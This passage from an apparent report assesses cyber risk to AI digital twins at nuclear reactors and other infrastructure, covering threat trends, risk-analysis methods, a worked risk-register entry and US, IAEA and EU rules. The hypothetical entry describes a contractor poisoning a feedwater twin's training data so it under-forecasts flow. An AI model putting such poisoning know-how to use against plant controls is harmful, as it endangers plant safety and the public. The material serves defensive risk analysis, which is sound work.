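It is uncertain how soon ordinary attackers will have models this capable. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the same lag would put its abilities in downloadable models between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its result doesn't predict whether these models will match the most recent jumps in capability. A plant that reviews its risk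 scores only at refuelling outages, perhaps 18 months apart, should still plan for attackers having such models before its next review.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The review identifies old weaknesses that organisations have not fixed as the main danger.

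When the review came out in early November, experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities a typical attacker would lack. This partly supports the older view that sophisticated attacks remain rare. But the NCSC wrote this before the Zero Energy results came out. Its response to those results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), states that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

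An attacker's skill may never have been a good guide to the danger they pose. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied real cases of attackers misusing AI and found patterns that cast doubt on judging attackers by their technical sophistication. For infrastructure, motive may matter more. Hostile states could already hire experts before AI could do the same work, and the head of the NCSC has attributed most attacks on British infrastructure to such states (*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI).

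Defenders also benefit from the same models. The British government has tested frontier AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The NCSC expects defenders to keep an advantage because they control the environment and can monitor and change it. A reactor operator has more of that control than most organisations, since a plant's control network changes slowly and its normal traffic is predictable.

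### No reported attacks to count

Nobody seems to have publicly reported an attack on the inference of a deployed digital twin at a reactor or in a grid or water system. The cases in the literature are experiments and hypothetical scenarios. Stuxnet is not an example because it didn't involve a digital twin.

This doesn't show that the likelihood is low. If attacks happen at random and none have occurred in N years of twin operation, the highest yearly rate consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is about

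3 / N

Ten twins running for five years each would provide 50 twin-years of data. Even if no attacks were recorded in that time, the result would be consistent with an attack on 6 percent of twins each year. The calculation assumes that staff notice and report every attack. A maintenance forecast that an attacker slowly falsified might look like an ordinary modelling error, and the owner might have no duty to publish it.

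An analyst who writes "one attack in 1,000 years" in a risk register is guessing. It would be more honest to record how many people can reach the twin's data and how many of them could do so unobserved. Staff can count both and check whether a change to the network lowers either number.

### Starting from the consequence or the control action

Two other methods need no estimate of how often attacks occur. Idaho National Laboratory developed the first, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a determined attacker will get in. The team begins with the few events the organisation most needs to prevent, such as losing all feedwater while the backup supply also fails. It then maps the systems and people those events depend on, works out how an attacker could cause them, and changes the design to block the path.

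This method can save a plant a lot of work. If no output of the twin can contribute to any of those events, the twin needs ordinary security but not the strictest protection. If an output can contribute, the best remedy may be a mechanical stop on a valve instead of a better anomaly detector, because a stop works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The method is weakest at the start, when the team lists the events to prevent. A team that lists only sudden disasters will overlook a model that gradually delays inspections, and it may neglect attacks that only cost money.

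The second method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

| How the action is unsafe | Feedwater example | A false inference that could cause it |
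|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The valve stays still as the water level falls | The twin forecasts plenty of water |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The valve opens although the level is already high | The twin forecasts a shortage |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve opens after the level has passed its limit | The forecast describes conditions from a minute ago |
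| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Flow stays low after the plant has settled | The twin still reports a transient |

STPA finds problems that a list of broken parts would miss. In the third row, the forecast could arrive too late even if the sensor, model and valve all worked properly. The method also covers human actions. If an engineer decides when to inspect a pipe, the inspection is a control action, and a false forecast can delay it.

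But STPA produces long lists of scenarios without ranking them. A plant with dozens of valves and several twins could have hundreds, most of them harmless. A team can combine the two methods reasonably well by using the consequence-first method to choose which processes deserve a detailed study, then using STPA to find how a twin could disturb them. A matrix can still display the results, as long as its impact scores measure effects on the plant.

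### One complete risk entry

A risk register should trace each attack from the attacker's access to the plant's recovery. The example below is for a hypothetical pressurised water reactor. Its digital twin forecasts the feedwater flow into one steam generator and may adjust that flow by up to 5 percent without human approval. The model is retrained during each refuelling outage.

| Field | Entry |
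|---|---|
| Asset | The feedwater forecasting model and the stored data it learns from |
| Access | A contractor can change the stored data during an outage |
| Alteration | Past flow values are too high, so the retrained model learns a false relationship |
| Wrong inference | The twin forecasts more water than the steam generator will receive |
| Action taken | The controller reduces feedwater by the full 5 percent, and the water level falls |
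| Barrier | The 5 percent limit; a low-level scram using separate sensors; a backup feedwater supply that starts automatically |
| Outcome | Most likely, operators take over; otherwise the reactor scrams and loses two days of output |
| Detection | Forecast flow disagrees with measured flow; the stored data no longer match an offline record |
| Recovery | Switch the twin off and use the ordinary controller; restore trusted data; retrain and test before reconnecting |

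The 5 percent limit does more than its brief mention suggests. Suppose the steam generator normally receives 500 kilograms of water per second, and the level reaches the scram limit after a net loss of 10,000 kilograms. A 5 percent cut is 25 kilograms per second, so operators have

10,000 / 25 = 400 seconds

or nearly seven minutes. If the twin could close the valve completely, they would have 20 seconds. The calculation pessimistically assumes that the ordinary controller does nothing to correct the falling level.

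The detection field can also include a number. If the flow meter is accurate to 1 percent, or 5 kilograms per second, a forecast that is wrong by 25 kilograms per second will clearly disagree with the live reading. This check would fail if the attacker could also falsify that reading, so the analyst should write a separate entry for that case, with the water level or the heat balance as the detector.

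A two-day shutdown would cost about $2 million in lost output. If a check that compares forecast and measured flow stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise cause a scram, it saves an average of $1.8 million per attack. If the check costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself when such attacks happen more than once every 36 years. The plant's managers may not know the true rate, but they can judge whether it is likely to be above or below this break-even rate. The check would also catch ordinary modelling errors, so the real break-even rate is lower.

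The entry assumes the attack can't also disable the backup feedwater supply. That assumption matters more than any other for the chance of core damage, so someone should confirm it by tracing the wiring, software and maintenance computers that the two systems share.

Recovery is easy to neglect because it comes after the attack. Spirito and colleagues, in their 2023 guide, recommend that developers keep earlier versions of each model so they can restore one if needed and more easily find when a problem began. They also suggest tracking changes to training data with blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. An ordinary log stored offline would probably work just as well for a single plant. Staff should also time how long it takes to switch off the twin and run the plant without it, because a plant that can't run without its twin would have to shut down.

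### US reactor rules

The main American rule, section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, dates from 2009. It requires power reactor owners to protect the digital systems that carry out or support safety, security and emergency functions. These systems must withstand cyberattacks up to the "design basis threat", the standard adversary that the NRC defines for planning. Regulatory Guide 5.71, revised in 2023, describes one acceptable way to comply.

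Whether the rule covers a system depends on what the system does, so it would almost certainly cover a twin that adjusts feedwater. In 2010 the commission decided that the rule also covers equipment on the electricity-generating side of a plant if its failure could cause an unplanned reactor shutdown. It is less clear whether the rule covers a twin that only advises on maintenance. Its owner might argue that engineers make the decisions and that the twin supports no safety function, but a false forecast could leave safety equipment in poor condition.

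The rule and its guide mostly cover controlling access, separating and monitoring networks, and responding to attacks. They don't specify how accurate a model must remain under adversarial inputs or how to check it for a trojan, so a plant could meet every access requirement and still install a model that already contained one.

Nuclear plant owners must tell the NRC within an hour of discovering a cyberattack that harmed a safety, security or emergency function, and within four hours of discovering one that could have. An attack on a maintenance twin might meet neither condition, which is one reason the absence of public cases is weak evidence that no such attacks have happened.

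In October 2024, the NRC proposed a more consequence-based approach to cybersecurity for new types of reactor. Under its proposed Part 53 framework, the strength of a plant's programme would match what an attack could cause, including a radioactive release above the limit for people off site or the loss of digital functions that protect nuclear material. A small reactor that stayed safe whatever its digital twin did could have a simpler programme.

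That approach makes sense for public safety, but it leaves other losses to the owner. An attack could damage a turbine or cut power to a city without any radiological consequence. The approach also depends on a correct analysis of possible releases, including its assumptions about passive cooling and the condition of equipment that a twin may monitor.

These rules may also change. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens. Anyone preparing a licence application should check the current text.

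The NRC has studied digital twins in some detail but has not written binding requirements for them. Its 2023 report by Yadav and colleagues states that it neither sets requirements nor changes the agency's positions. The report identifies several gaps, including a lack of good test data for future plants and the need to build cybersecurity into advanced sensors. The NRC has since listed two 2025 reports on monitoring the condition of equipment, one about testing components while a plant is in service. That work is relevant to how an attack could lead to an accident slowly, through maintenance.

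In their guide, Spirito and colleagues urge regulators to extend cybersecurity guidelines to AI. They also want plants to assess the risks and study human factors before introducing it. The human-factors study would be especially useful for an advisory twin, because the twin's effect depends on how often operators accept its advice without checking.

### International guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance that binds a country only if that country adopts it. *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) recommends assigning a plant's functions to security levels based on the consequences of a compromise, then grouping systems into zones with controlled connections. A twin that reads data from a highly protected zone and sends commands back would cross the zone's boundary in both directions, so the path its commands take needs at least as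 much protection as the equipment it controls.

The IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018) ranks an unnoticed change to what a system does as worse than a visible failure. By that standard, a twin that keeps giving plausible false answers is a bigger problem than one that stops working. The Idaho matrices, which score lost accuracy, don't capture this difference. Neither IAEA document gives a procedure for testing a trained model against adversarial examples or trojans.

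In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from existing safety and security engineering and adapt it where AI differs. The care a system needs depends on the consequences of failure and how much it does without human involvement. The regulators also recognise that an AI component's chance of failure is hard to quantify, so designers should ensure that the rest of the plant can tolerate a failure.

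That advice suits digital twins well. The 5 percent limit in the feedwater example is this kind of arrangement, and engineers can calculate the limit's effect without knowing how reliable the model is. But the paper sets out principles rather than requirements, so two developers could follow it sincerely and still disagree about whether a twin needed a separate team to attack it before use.

The most directly relevant guidance for other infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate led the group of agencies from seven countries that published it. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies ask owners to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether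 a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and ensure that systems can fail safely.

They also favour designs that push data out of the control network over ones that let an outside AI system reach in. Purdue's one-way link follows the same idea. But the principles are voluntary and set no minimum standard for how well a twin must perform under attack. A water company with two engineers and 30-year-old controllers may agree with all of them but lack the money to apply them.

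NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary too. Analysts can use it as a checklist, to check that they have considered poisoning, evasion and altered models, and as a shared set of definitions. It doesn't rank the attacks by importance for a particular plant or define how much protection is enough.

### The EU AI Act

Of these texts, only the European Union's AI Act both names attacks on models and legally requires protection against them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

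Most of those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, which include critical infrastructure. The duties start on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Whether a twin will count as high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's introduction describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A twin that monitors for dangerous steam-generator levels seems to fit. One that schedules maintenance or reduces costs might not, even if its errors could eventually affect safety. The Act also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an anomaly detector used only to catch intruders would probably be exempt from these duties.

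The high-risk duties also generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A company could install a twin in 2027 and run it for years without having to meet them. Many twins need regular retraining, and it is unclear how much a model would have to change before the duties applied.
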